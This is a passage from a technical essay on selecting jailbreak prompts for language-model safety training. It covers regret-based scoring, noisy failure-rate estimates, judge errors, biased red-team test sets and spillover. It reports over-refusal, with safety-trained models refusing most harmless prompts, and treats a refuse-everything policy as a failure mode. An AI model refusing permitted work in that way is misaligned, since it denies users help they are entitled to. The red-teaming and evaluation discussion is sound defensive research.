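For safety training we can work out what the bias does. Give each safe answer a score of 1 and each unsafe answer 0. The version of eva for online training uses the best score minus the average, which is:

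$$\hat R(x)=\begin{cases}f_{\text{cur}}(x)&\text{if at least one sampled answer is safe}\\0&\text{if every sampled answer is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

Using the best achievable answer as the reference is the same as the absolute rule, except that it drops the prompts on which the model always fails. Only five of the 5,000 jailbreaks that Gupta and colleagues tested were of this kind, so the two rules would have chosen almost the same prompts. The best-minus-worst version is much cruder because it gives a score of 1 to every prompt with both safe and unsafe answers, whether the model failed once in 64 tries or 63 times.

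### The policy that refuses everything

In safety training, developers have no need to search for a safe answer, since a refusal is nearly always available. If only safety counts, a policy that refuses everything scores 1 on every prompt. The best achievable score is therefore always 1, and the current model's regret is:

$$R(x)=1-\big(1-f_{\text{cur}}(x)\big)=f_{\text{cur}}(x)=V_{\text{abs}}(x)$$

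Regret and absolute vulnerability are then the same number.

This weakens the argument from the mazes, where the lowest-score adversary failed because it could build mazes that nobody could solve. When only safety counts, every prompt has a safe response, so an attacker rewarded for the current model's failures cannot drift towards unsolvable prompts. The danger is instead that the model learns to refuse everything, and measuring regret on safety alone does not prevent that.

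Regret differs from absolute vulnerability in two cases. The first is when the judge marks even the safest possible answer as unsafe. For instance, a judge that penalizes any repetition of an offensive phrase from the prompt may flag a refusal that quotes the phrase. Let $e(x)$ be the lowest failure rate the judge would report for any policy on prompt $x$. Regret is then $f_{\text{cur}}(x)-e(x)$, which subtracts the judge's unavoidable errors.

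The other case is when helpfulness counts too, so that refusing a harmless request costs something. Consider again the four invented prompts: A breaks most models, B breaks only the current one, C is a harmless request whose ordinary answer the judge usually marks unsafe, and D is one on which the current model has improved. On A, B and D, let a safe answer score 1 and an unsafe one 0. On C, let a helpful answer score 1 if the judge passes it, and let everything else, including a refusal, score 0. If the current model always tries to help with C, the regrets are:

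| Prompt | Current model's score | Best achievable score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

Ranking by regret gives A, B, D, C. The absolute rule put C first because of the judge's mistake, and the relative rule put B ahead of A because the reference model also failed on A. Regret avoids both problems, but only because the score accounts for C being a harmless request. If the score measured only safety, a refusal would score 1 on C, the regret would be 0.90, and C would rank first again.

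Regret also depends on which policies count as possible. If an attacker asks for JSON nested 50 levels deep, current language models may be unable to produce it reliably, but a model that can run a short program could do so easily. The best achievable score is therefore low if we count only models without tools, which makes the regret low, but the same failure has high regret if we allow tools.

### A request with two kinds of user

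Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Suppose a user asks for a working program that exploits a known flaw in web-server software. Nine in ten people who send this prompt are administrators testing their own servers, and one in ten is an attacker. The model cannot tell which is which. It can write the program, explain the flaw and how to fix it, or refuse. These invented scores combine the value of the help with the harm done:

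| Answer | Score with an administrator | Score with an attacker | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working program | 1 | −6 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Explanation and fix | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best answer for an administrator scores 1 and the best for an attacker scores 0, which gives the regrets in the last column. Refusing has a regret of 1 with an administrator and 0 with an attacker. Maximizing the lowest score selects the refusal, because the other answers can score below zero. Minimax regret selects the explanation, which also has the highest average score.

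We can compare two models using a judge that marks only the working program as unsafe. The first model writes the program 20% of the time and gives the explanation otherwise, so its failure rate is 0.20. Its average score is 0.524, which is 0.056 below the best achievable average of 0.58. The second model always refuses, so its failure rate is zero, but its average score is 0.58 below the best achievable. The second model therefore needs no correction under the absolute rule, even though its refusal is the much larger problem when measured by regret.

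A policy that knew who was asking would give administrators the program and refuse attackers, for an average of 0.90. No real model can do that from the prompt alone, so even the best possible answer has a regret of 0.32 when measured against 0.90. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this remainder *irreducible regret*, and it weakens their guarantee. An adversary can earn a steady reward from prompts that hide the user's purpose, much as the lowest-score adversary did from unsolvable mazes. Once the model's regret on other prompts falls below that level, improving on them no longer helps under minimax regret. In this example, developers can avoid the problem by comparing the model with the best policy that has the same information, which brings the benchmark back down to 0.58.

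The result also depends on how developers value help and harm. If both harms were 20 times as large, the program would average −11.1 and the explanation −0.37, so refusing would be best. For requests this dangerous, regret is a failure rate weighted by harm, and it ranks prompts much as the absolute rule does.

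## Measuring failure rates on prompts that were chosen for failing

Regret, like the absolute and relative scores, is calculated from a failure rate, which the invented examples so far have treated as known. In practice, developers estimate it from a limited number of sampled answers and then keep the prompts with the highest estimates. Some of those prompts rank high because the model is weak on them, and others because unusually many of the sampled answers happened to be bad.

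### A fall from 50% to 30% with no training

Suppose the true failure rates in a pool of prompts follow a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has density $9(1-p)^8$ for rates $p$ between 0 and 1. Most prompts then have low rates. The average is 10%, and only about one prompt in 500 has a true rate above 50%.

Developers sample $n$ answers to a prompt and count $k$ failures. By Bayes' rule, the expected true rate of that prompt is then:

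$$\frac{1+k}{10+n}$$

For a prompt that failed five times in ten, this is 6/20, or 30%. If developers ran all such prompts on the same model again, the failure rate would drop from 50% to about 30%. If they had trained the model in between with a method that had no effect, the method would seem to have removed two fifths of the failures.

| Failures in ten answers | Share of the pool (%) | Measured rate (%) | Average true rate (%) |
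|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 50 | 30 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 80 | 45 |

This is regression to the mean. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, about 217 would fail at least five times in ten, although only about 20 have a true failure rate above one half. Prompts with no failures at first would also regress toward the mean, failing 5% of the time on a retest, so a developer who tracked the prompts left out of training might conclude that the model had got worse on them.

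We can rewrite the formula as a weighted average of the measured rate and the pool's average:

$$\rho\,\frac{k}{n}+(1-\rho)\times 0.10,\qquad \rho=\frac{n}{n+10}$$

The weight $\rho$ is the reliability of the measurement, the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences between prompts. With ten answers per prompt, it is 0.5, so the expected rate is halfway between the measured rate and the average. With 64 answers, the number Gupta and colleagues used, it would be 0.86, and a prompt that failed half the time would have an expected rate of about 45%.

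Reliability depends on the pool as well as on the number of answers. Twenty answers would give 0.67 in the invented pool, but Chang and colleagues got between 0.935 and 0.953 from twenty answers when they checked twelve of their small models. Those models almost always refused some jailbreaks and almost always complied with others, so the real differences were large compared with the noise. In a much safer model, the real differences would be small compared with the noise. If the average failure rate were 1% instead of 10%, with true rates following a Beta(1,99) distribution, ten answers would give a reliability of only 0.09, and a prompt that failed five times in ten would have an expected true rate of 5.5%. As training succeeds, developers need more answers to measure failure rates as reliably as before.

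### Differences are noisier than the rates themselves

The relative score depends on two measurements, and selecting prompts with high scores favors those where chance raised the current model's measured failure rate or lowered the reference model's. Suppose the reference model is an exact copy of the current model. On some prompt the current model fails five times in ten and the copy never fails in ten, so the measured relative score is 0.50. Because the models are identical, these are 20 answers from one model with five failures among them, so the expected true rate is 6/30, or 20%, for both. On a retest, the current model's rate falls from 50% to about 20%, the copy's rises from 0% to about 20%, and the relative score falls to about zero.

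For two sets of scores that vary equally and have the same reliability $\rho$, there is a simple formula for the reliability of their difference:

$$\rho_{\text{diff}}=\frac{\rho-r}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the measured scores. The formula comes from scaling each set of scores to have a variance of 1. The variance of the difference is then $2(1-r)$. Noise accounts for $2(1-\rho)$ of that, because luck affects each model's answers independently. The remaining $2(\rho-r)$ reflects real differences between the models.

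Noise also makes two sets of scores look less alike than they are, so $r$ is the true correlation multiplied by $\rho$. With an assumed reliability of 0.95 and the true correlations that Chang and colleagues estimated, the results are:

| Reference model | True correlation | Measured correlation | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining run on the same data | 0.811 | 0.770 | 0.78 |
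| Second post-training of the same run | 0.984 | 0.935 | 0.23 |

Both models' failure rates are measured very well here, but the measured gap between two nearly identical models is mostly noise. If the two fail equally often overall, a prompt with a measured gap of 20 points would show a gap of about 5 points on a retest. If the reference model came from a separate run, the retest would show a gap of about 16 points.

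Collecting more answers improves reliability slowly. To raise it from 0.23 to 0.8, developers would need about 260 answers to each prompt from each model instead of 20. For the 3,212 jailbreaks in that study, that is about 1.7 million answers for one pair of models.

A near-identical reference is still useful for questions about groups of prompts. Noise averages out over a few hundred prompts that share a disguise, so developers can tell that a family of attacks has become more effective even when they can't tell which prompts did.

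### Fresh answers, shrinkage and larger samples

The easiest way to get an unbiased failure rate is to choose prompts using half of the answers and measure their failure rates on the other half, as Chang and colleagues did. But choosing from fewer answers is less accurate. In the invented pool, five answers have a reliability of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for all ten, so more of the prompts are chosen by luck. For the relative score, developers also have to split the reference model's answers.

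Another option is to shrink each estimate towards the pool's average, as the formula $(1+k)/(10+n)$ does. This uses every answer for both selection and measurement, and requires no extra answers. Shrinkage can change the order of the estimates only if some prompts have more answers than others. A prompt that failed twice in two answers has a measured rate of 100% and an expected true rate of 25%. One that failed 10 times in 20 has a measured rate of 50% but an expected true rate of 37%, so it should rank higher.

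Shrinkage needs a separate average for each family of attacks. A pool might contain thousands of plain requests that the model nearly always refuses and a few dozen versions of a new jailbreak that works 60% of the time. If one version worked in five of ten attempts, its estimated rate should move up towards 60%. Shrinking it towards the overall average would lower it instead and hide part of the developers' most important discovery.

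Sampling more answers avoids these assumptions, and doing it in two stages takes far fewer answers than sampling every prompt heavily. Raising the reliability to 0.9 in the invented pool takes 90 answers per prompt, or 900,000 for 10,000 prompts. Developers could instead sample ten answers to every prompt, then sample 90 more only for the 217 or so that failed at least five times, and score those prompts on the new answers alone. That takes about 120,000 answers. However, a prompt with a true failure rate of 50% has a 38% chance of failing fewer than five times in its first ten answers, and the second stage would then leave it out.

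### Testing patterns of failure

Developers also look for patterns among the failures. They might notice that the model seems weak when a request is encoded in Base64 or set inside a play. Anyone who checks 40 such ideas against the same failures will probably find one that looks well supported, even if none of them is right.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which patterns to report. It starts from a list of yes/no properties of the prompts, which auditors must fix before they look at the errors. The *lift* of a property is the error rate on prompts that have it minus the error rate on prompts that don't. The procedure then goes as follows:

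1. Divide the prompts into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. Compute the lift of every property on the discovery set.
3. Shuffle a property's yes/no labels among the prompts, keeping the number of each the same, and compute the lift again. Repeat this 100 or 200 times, with properties drawn at random from the list. The shuffled properties are *decoys*, and any lift they have is due to chance.
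4. Use the decoys to set a threshold that a real property's lift must reach.
5. Report a property only if its lift on the holdout set has the same sign and is at least 10 percentage points.

For the threshold, JANUS estimates what share of the selected properties could be there by chance. If $D$ of $K$ decoys and $R$ of $L$ real properties reach the threshold, the estimate is:

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}$$

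Suppose 4 of 200 decoys (2%) reach the threshold. We would then expect about 0.8 of 40 real properties to reach it by chance. If eight real properties reach it, an estimated 10% of those are chance findings, the most that Repantis and colleagues allow.

JANUS was tested with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions with known answers, not on safety. In one task, the model had to find a code by following links between tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when the search took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four closely related ones, and one other. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

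A side analysis on LongBench v2, one of those benchmarks, shows why the checks are needed. On the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had lifts of at least 10 points, but only one of the 20 had a larger lift than 95% of the decoys. Questions whose material was dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery set, but the difference was 5 points on the holdout set.

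The decoys seem to add little. A standard permutation test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a common adjustment for testing many ideas at once, confirmed the same patterns as JANUS when it used the same holdout check. It also raised fewer false alarms. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no pattern could be real, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs on the LongBench data, compared with 1.4% for the standard test. With 1,000 decoys instead of 100, the rate for JANUS fell to 3.7%. Developers could therefore use the standard test instead, as long as they keep the fixed list and the holdout set.

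Finding no pattern in these samples of 115 to 160 questions is weak evidence that none exists. In simulations with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed a difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the setup, before JANUS had an 80% chance of confirming it. A jailbreak family that raises the failure rate by 10 points would matter a great deal to a developer, and an audit this small would almost always miss it.

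### Errors that survive a retest

Sampling fresh answers corrects for luck, but not for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two problems with terms from measurement theory. *Reliability* concerns random variation, and *validity* concerns whether the number measures what it is supposed to.

Chang and colleagues' scores had high reliability but much lower validity. Two of the researchers labeled 400 answers from across the 150 models by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each answer. The judge was supposed to flag every answer that wasn't a refusal. It flagged 54.9% of them, while the researchers labeled only 29.7% as non-refusals. The judge caught 97.7% of the non-refusals they identified, but only 52.8% of the answers it flagged were among them.

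Based on the judge's labels, the average failure rate across all the models and jailbreaks was 0.528. (The match with the 52.8% is a coincidence.) For each of the two main sources of prompts, Chang and colleagues corrected the judge's rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed. The corrected average is 0.278, with a 95% interval from 0.230 to 0.324. Nearly half of the measured vulnerability therefore came from the judge's errors, even though the measurements hardly changed from one half of the answers to the other.

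This correction works for an average but can't change a ranking, because multiplying every score from one source by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A separate correction for each prompt would have been based on at most two labeled answers.

Faulty test questions cause the same kind of steady error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from fifteen popular benchmarks on which the best models already scored highly. One mathematics problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". Another describes 14 bags of cookies, but the question is how many bags there are and the listed answer is 2. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad questions or wrong answer keys.

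The other errors were real mistakes by the models, and some were surprising. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen because there was no spoon, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, which were the leading ones in January 2025, failed to identify "it" as the coffee. A developer who had blamed all the remaining errors on bad questions would have missed this failure.

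Vendrow and colleagues found the bad questions by giving each one to several models and reading every case that at least one model got wrong. Developers can do the same with their highest-ranked jailbreaks, since reading the answers to a few hundred prompts takes little effort compared with training on the wrong prompts. But the method can't find a question with a wrong answer key if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. In safety testing, it would miss unsafe answers that the judge passes, because nobody reads those.

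### What subtraction does to the judge's errors

A reference model can cancel steady errors that a retest leaves in place. Let $s$ be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and $a$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate on a prompt is $p$, the judge will report, on average:

$$f=s\,p+a(1-p)=a+(s-a)\,p$$

The audit figures from Chang and colleagues imply that $s$ is about 0.98 and $a$ about 0.37, counting every non-refusal as unsafe. A prompt that the model always refuses would then get a failure rate of 0.37. If the judge treats both models alike, subtracting one from the other gives:

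$$f_{\text{cur}}-f_{\text{ref}}=(s-a)\,(p_{\text{cur}}-p_{\text{ref}})$$

Subtraction cancels the false alarms, so a prompt that both models handle equally well scores zero. But it also leaves a measured difference smaller than the true one. With these figures, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as about 12. On a prompt like C in the table of four, where the judge wrongly flags perhaps nine safe answers in ten, it would appear as less than 2. Subtraction therefore keeps such prompts out of training whether or not the current model has a real weakness on them.

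The judge doesn't always treat both models alike. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight common ways of judging harm to the same set of answers. The answers came from two of Meta's models, each attacked with 520 harmful requests to which GCG had added its strings of odd characters. One of the authors also labeled every answer by hand. These are the attack success rates from the hand labels and from the two automatic judges that disagreed most about the models:

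| Judge | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 4.2 |

With Llama-3 as the current model and Llama-2 as the reference, OpenAI Moderation's scores show a regression and the HarmBench classifier's show an improvement, while the hand labels show almost no difference. Wan and colleagues traced both results to particular kinds of answer. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 answers from Llama-3 that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Its input is the answer without the request, so it rates a model as more dangerous if its refusals name the harmful subject than if they just say no.

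Some disagreements between judges are about what counts as harm, so more accurate judges would not settle them. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the judges flagged the story as violence, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and found that 23 did not define harm. The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

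A close relative of the current model should cancel more of the judge's errors, because the two models write similar answers and the judge mislabels them in similar ways. Chang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they had people label answers from four models. The correlation between two models was higher if they came from the same pretraining run, by 0.203 with the judge's labels and by 0.156 with the human labels. We would expect this gap if the judge made the same mistakes on near-identical answers, but it could also be chance, since the interval on the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

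If it is real, developers have to choose between more sampling noise and more judge error. A near-identical reference cancels the judge's mistakes best but leaves a difference that is mostly noise, while a more distant one gives a more reliable difference that includes more of those mistakes. Extra sampling reduces only the noise, so for a distant reference it is more useful to follow Wan and colleagues' advice to check the judge against a small set of hand labels and see whether a comparison holds under more than one judge.

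### Test sets built from an older model's failures

The same problems affect the tests that companies use to show that a new model is safer. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had succeeded against a defender over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The test is demanding because the model has to resist attacks stronger than any it saw from that set in training.

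In the invented pool, about half of the prompts fail at least once in ten answers. Their average measured failure rate is 19%, against 0% for the rest, but the true averages are 14.5% and 5%, so luck exaggerates the difference between the two halves. Retesting the prompts that failed would therefore give a lower average rate even without training. If Wallace and colleagues sampled new answers both before and after training, this effect doesn't contribute to the change they measured.

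Grading errors lower GPT-5.6's test score and may account for part of its remaining failures. If the grader marks an attack as successful whatever the defender does, the attack will have a very high measured success rate, so it goes into the stronger half, which is used for testing. This split also keeps the worst grading errors out of training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two test sets that depend on older models' failures. OpenAI built one, the Production Benchmarks, around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". The other is a fixed set of jailbreaks by GPT-Red and other attackers, who were instructed to break earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused more of these jailbreaks than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are expected, because the prompts were designed to break earlier models,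 and attributes Astra's high scores to its robustness training.

Selection alone could produce part of that lead. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe overall, with failure rates that follow the invented distribution, and developers build a test from the prompts on which the old model failed five times in ten. New answers from the old model would fail about 30% of the time. If the two models' true rates correlate at 0.811 and the relationship is roughly linear, the new model would fail on:

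$$0.10+0.811\times(0.30-0.10)\approx 0.26$$

If the correlation were only 0.55, the new model would fail 21% of the time and seem to have removed almost a third of the failures, although a test built from the new model's failures would have favored the old model by just as much. Rerunning the old model corrects for the drop from 50% to 30%, which is luck, but not for the drop from 30% to 21%, which comes from testing the old model on its own particular weaknesses.

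OpenAI took half of the jailbreaks from an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training. This is a good check on whether Astra merely learned to recognize the style of its training attacks, but it doesn't remove the selection bias, since this attacker was also trying to break earlier models. OpenAI's multi-turn test is better evidence because attackers adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers, so every model faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, so at least some of the improvement is real.

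Companies have a good reason to build tests from failures. OpenAI replaced an older test set with the harder Production Benchmarks because its models' scores on the old set had become too high to measure further progress. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how little easy prompts can show. Suppose a model's rate of unsafe answers is either 1% or 0.5%. If it answers 138 independent prompts safely, the odds that it has the higher rate fall by half. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 safe answers lower those odds by only 23%.

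A well-chosen attack is far more informative than an ordinary prompt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% to provide as much evidence. But an attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often can't distinguish between them, however high its success rate. The current model fails on prompt A at a rate of 0.80 and the reference at 0.78, so the prompt is nearly useless for telling them apart, even though the current model may need training on it.

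Developers can still compare the two models fairly on hard prompts by taking equal numbers of prompts from each model's failures and scoring both models on new answers. This takes more work than reusing an old test, because failures of a very safe new model are hard to find. Building the test from a third model's failures may be easier, provided that the third model is about equally related to both.

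## Predicting what training on a prompt will change

Even a perfectly measured failure rate only describes the model before training. Developers choose prompts for what training on them will change, and training may barely lower a high failure rate on one prompt but greatly lower a modest rate on another. Absolute and relative vulnerability are both proxies for the effect of training, and each predicts it well only under certain conditions.

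### The effect on the prompt itself

Take two copies of the current model and train them identically, except that one copy also trains on prompt $x$. Write $f_{\text{with}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{without}}(x)$ for their failure rates on $x$ afterwards. The effect of training on that prompt is:

$$\delta(x)=f_{\text{without}}(x)-f_{\text{with}}(x)$$

A positive number means fewer failures.

In the table of four invented prompts, the current model fails on A at a rate of 0.80 and on B at a rate of 0.30. Suppose training on A would lower its rate to 0.75, training on B would lower its rate to 0.02, and neither rate would change without that training. The effect is then 0.05 for A and 0.28 for B. The absolute rule ranks A first, even though training on B prevents more than five times as many failures per use. The relative rule scores A at 0.02 and B at 0.28, so it correctly ranks B first.

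I chose those numbers to suit the relative rule. The absolute rule gives the right order whenever training removes the same share of failures from every prompt, since the effect is then a fixed multiple of $f_{\text{cur}}(x)$. In the example, training removes 6% of the failures on A and 93% of those on B. The relative rule gives the right order whenever training closes the same share of the gap between the current model and the reference model. That is plausible if the reference has already had the training that the current model is about to get. It is less plausible if the reference is an old checkpoint, because the old model's failure rate puts no limit on how far training can go. (Regret makes the same kind of assumption about the gap to the best achievable score.)

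### The effect on every other prompt

Users send a model many prompts that it never trained on, so the effect on one prompt is only part of what developers care about. Let $q(z)$ be how often users send prompt $z$, and $h(z)$ the harm done by an unsafe answer to it. The total benefit of training on $x$ is:

$$G(x)=\sum_z q(z)\,h(z)\,\big[f_{\text{without}}(z)-f_{\text{with}}(z)\big]$$

The sum is over all prompts $z$, but "with" and "without" still refer to training on $x$ alone. It counts only unsafe answers, so a complete measure would also subtract a penalty for any harmless requests the model starts refusing.

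Safety training on any one prompt can change how the model responds to others, because it answers all of them with the same parameters. Most medical studies assume that treating one patient does not affect another. Vaccines are a well-known exception, and the assumption also fails for customers who influence each other. In *Target the ego or target the group*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo worked with a telecommunications company on a randomized trial of a strategy that used customers' social ties to keep those likely to leave.

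This spillover can reverse the order of A and B, and so can frequency of use. The table below gives the number of unsafe answers avoided per million messages under three invented sets of assumptions, with equal harm throughout:

| Assumptions | Training on A | Training on B |
|---|---|---|
| Users send each prompt 100 times | 5 | 28 |
| Users send A 1,000 times and B 100 times | 50 | 28 |
| Users send each prompt 100 times, and training on A also lowers the failure rate by 2 points on 10,000 other messages with the same disguise | 205 | 28 |

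In the last row, nearly all of the benefit comes from messages other than A. Neither selection rule takes this into account.

The benefit of training on a prompt also depends on what else the model trains on, since more prompts that target the same weakness may add little. Developers therefore can't find the best set of prompts by picking those with the highest individual scores.

### How far spillover reaches

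Spillover can do harm as well as good. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard reinforcement learning for safety. The model then resisted 100% of the disguised requests in a sample from WildJailbreak, up from 45.2%, but it also refused 74.33% of harmless prompts, up from 1.67%.

They attribute much of this to particular words. To test this, they found the words in each harmful request that most affected the model's refusal, then had another model write harmless requests containing those words. With these requests added to the training, the model refused only 28.67% of harmless test prompts and still resisted every WildJailbreak request.

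Largely the same team got a similar result with another training method. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), safety training raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4.67% to 47.67%. Including harmless prompts in the training kept refusals to 22.33% but slightly lowered the model's average safety score, from 98.99% to 96.05%.

Safety training may not help on every prompt that needs it. A chat model normally receives a user's message inside a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the same harmful requests from real conversations with and without the template. Safety training raised the share of requests the model resisted by 42 percentage points with the template, but by only 24 points without it. Part of what the model learned therefore depended on the template.

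Measuring spillover directly would require training a copy of the model for each candidate prompt. A cheaper estimate uses gradients. The gradient $g_x$ of the loss on prompt $x$ shows how each parameter affects that loss, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ against it. The loss on another prompt $z$ then changes by approximately:

$$-\eta\,\langle g_x, g_z\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $x$ helps with $z$ too. If they point in opposite directions, it does damage.

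Sun and colleagues use this approximation to stop safety training from weakening a model's reasoning. When the safety gradient conflicts with the gradient for mathematics, programming and similar tasks, they remove the conflicting part. They also train on the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. Without these steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93.06% to 90.60% on a mathematics test and from 33.73% to 32.53% on a programming test. The differences are small, but the method shows that developers can estimate spillover for individual examples during training.

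Developers could in principle rank candidate jailbreaks the same way, by the inner product of each one's gradient with the average gradient over a sample of real use. But the approximation is only accurate for one small step, and a training run has hundreds of steps.

### High risk and high benefit

Doctors and marketers have long used the equivalent of the absolute rule, prioritizing the patients most likely to fall ill or the customers most likely to leave. More recently, researchers have compared this with prioritizing the people the treatment would help most.

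Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, combined data on 10,672 people from two randomized trials of blood pressure treatment. Half had intensive treatment, which aimed for a systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) below 120, and half had standard treatment, which aimed for below 140. The researchers used a causal forest to predict how much intensive treatment would lower each person's risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event over three years. A causal forest averages many decision trees, each built to find groups of people with different treatment effects.

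Choosing people for intensive treatment by predicted benefit lowered their risk more than choosing them by blood pressure. The average reduction was 9.36 percentage points among people with any predicted benefit, compared with 1.65 points among people with a blood pressure of at least 130. Preventing one event therefore meant treating 11 people rather than 61.

The second figure is hard to believe. In the two trials together, intensive treatment lowered the rate of events by 1.6 points, from 9.3% to 7.7%. The group with a predicted benefit contained 80% of the participants. If the treatment lowered their risk by 9.36 points, it must have raised the risk of the other 20% by about 30 points. I suspect that the forest partly fitted chance differences between participants, and that the same differences then made its predictions look good. Inoue and colleagues used a form of cross-validation meant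 to prevent this, but they also write that their result needs validation.

The first figure is more trustworthy and supports the main point without the forest. People above the usual blood pressure threshold benefited by 1.65 points, almost exactly the average for everyone in the trials. Choosing patients by this measure of risk therefore worked about as well as choosing them at random, at least among people already at high enough risk to join the trials.

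*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) found a similar problem in marketing, using two field experiments described in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* (American Marketing Association, 2023). A membership organization in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. In both experiments, the recipients were chosen at random.

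Ascarza used the results to predict how much an offer would change each customer's chance of leaving. Choosing customers by this prediction instead of by their risk of leaving lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, sending the offer to the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

The same procedure would work for safety training. Developers could run a pilot in which they train on a random sample of prompts, measure the changes against a control copy, and learn which features of a prompt predict a large effect. Two of those features would be the current model's and the reference model's failure rates on the prompt, and the pilot would show how much weight to give each. The pilot should sample whole families of similar prompts, because training on one prompt would also affect similar prompts left out of the sample.

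Safety developers can also include harm in the ranking by multiplying the expected change in failure rate by the harm of a failure. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* takes an equivalent approach to customers, ranking them by how much an offer would change both their chance of leaving and the money they later bring in, after the cost of the offer. In two field experiments, this was more profitable than competing methods.

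A problem can be important even when the expected benefit of training on it is low. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, argues that patients with a high risk and little to gain from the usual treatment need a different one. If training barely improves A, developers might instead block it with a separate classifier.

### Prompts that give no signal

In many current methods of reinforcement learning, prompts with extreme failure rates teach the model little, for a mechanical reason. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method both reasoning-model studies used, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its *advantage* is:

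$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation of }R}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the model. (A tiny constant in the advantage's denominator prevents division by zero in this case.)

Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With a failure rate of $p$, the chance that all $n$ answers agree is $p^n+(1-p)^n$:

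| Failure rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 92% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |

With the common group size of eight, a prompt that fails 98% of the time gives no signal in 85% of groups, the same share as a prompt that fails 2% of the time. Yet the prompt that fails 98% of the time is near the top of the absolute ranking.

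Groups that contain a rare failure have a strong effect. One unsafe answer among eight has an advantage of about −2.6, compared with −1 for each unsafe answer in an evenly split group. This only partly makes up for how rarely the failure appears.

The signal also fades as training succeeds. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that after about 100 steps, the average reward was close to its maximum and the part of the loss that drives learning had fallen sharply. By then the model had learned to refuse based on format and alarming words, and too little signal was left to correct this.

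### Filtering by difficulty

Developers can save computation by leaving out prompts that are likely to give no signal. Sun and colleagues define a prompt's difficulty $d$ as 1 minus its average reward. They first discard the easiest 10% of prompts, then draw from the rest with a probability proportional to:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

By default, $d^*$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. A prompt two standard deviations from the target difficulty $d^*$ is about a seventh as likely to be selected as one at $d^*$, so a few very hard prompts stay in, which Sun and colleagues consider essential for stable training. Liu, Sun and colleagues also limited their harmful prompts to those of moderate difficulty.

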